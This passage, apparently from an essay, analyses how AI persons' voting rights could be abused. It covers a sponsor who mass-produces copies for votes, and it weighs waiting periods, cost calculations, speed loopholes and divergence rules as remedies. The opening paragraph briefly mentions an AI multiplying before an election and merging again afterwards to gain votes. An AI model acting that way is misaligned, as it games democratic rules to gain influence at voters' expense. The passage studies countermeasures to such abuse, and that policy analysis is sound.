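Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. A waiting period for new copies would defeat that plan. It would also stop an AI from multiplying before an election and merging again afterwards, a trick that a commenter mentions in *Ideas wanted*. And it would give copies time to diverge, which answers part of the argument that they share one will.

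A waiting period mainly raises the price of a vote. Suppose the $10 pays for one month of running a copy. A seven-year wait, which Schwitzgebel gives as a typical time before an immigrant can apply for citizenship, raises the cost to $840, so $1 million buys 1,190 votes instead of 100,000. He thinks eighteen years would be excessive for minds that are already mature, and that seven could still bring political chaos after a few election cycles.

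A sponsor could run his copies at a hundredth of normal speed for a hundredth of the cost. Each copy would then cost $8.40 over the seven years, and he could afford about 119,000 of them, but each would have less than 26 days of experience. If the law counted experienced time instead, he could run the copies a thousand times faster and finish the seven years in under three days. The rule would have to require both seven calendar years and seven years of experience. That would bring the cost back to about $840 per copy, since Shulman and Bostrom's source expects the cost of extra speed to rise roughly in proportion at first.

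A sponsor who planned further ahead than Compound's attackers could get around even a seven-year wait by starting a new batch of copies every year. Once the first batch was seven years old, he would gain new voters every year. He would spend nothing while he waited if the copies earned enough to cover their running costs.

The club could also require copies to have diverged by some minimum amount, but commenters on *Ideas wanted* said that a percentage would be easy to game and that people could design minds that never diverged in the ways that mattered. One added that if the government decided how far a copy's opinions must differ from the original's, it might as well set the policy itself.

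Schwitzgebel considers a more thorough remedy, building AI persons so that they reproduce as slowly and expensively as humans do. Creating a voter would then be expensive for everyone, and existing institutions could treat each new mind much as they treat a child. He admits that AI persons might find the restriction needless. The remedy also depends on every developer following the same design, and a sponsor who wanted 100,000 votes would have good reason to look for a developer who didn't.
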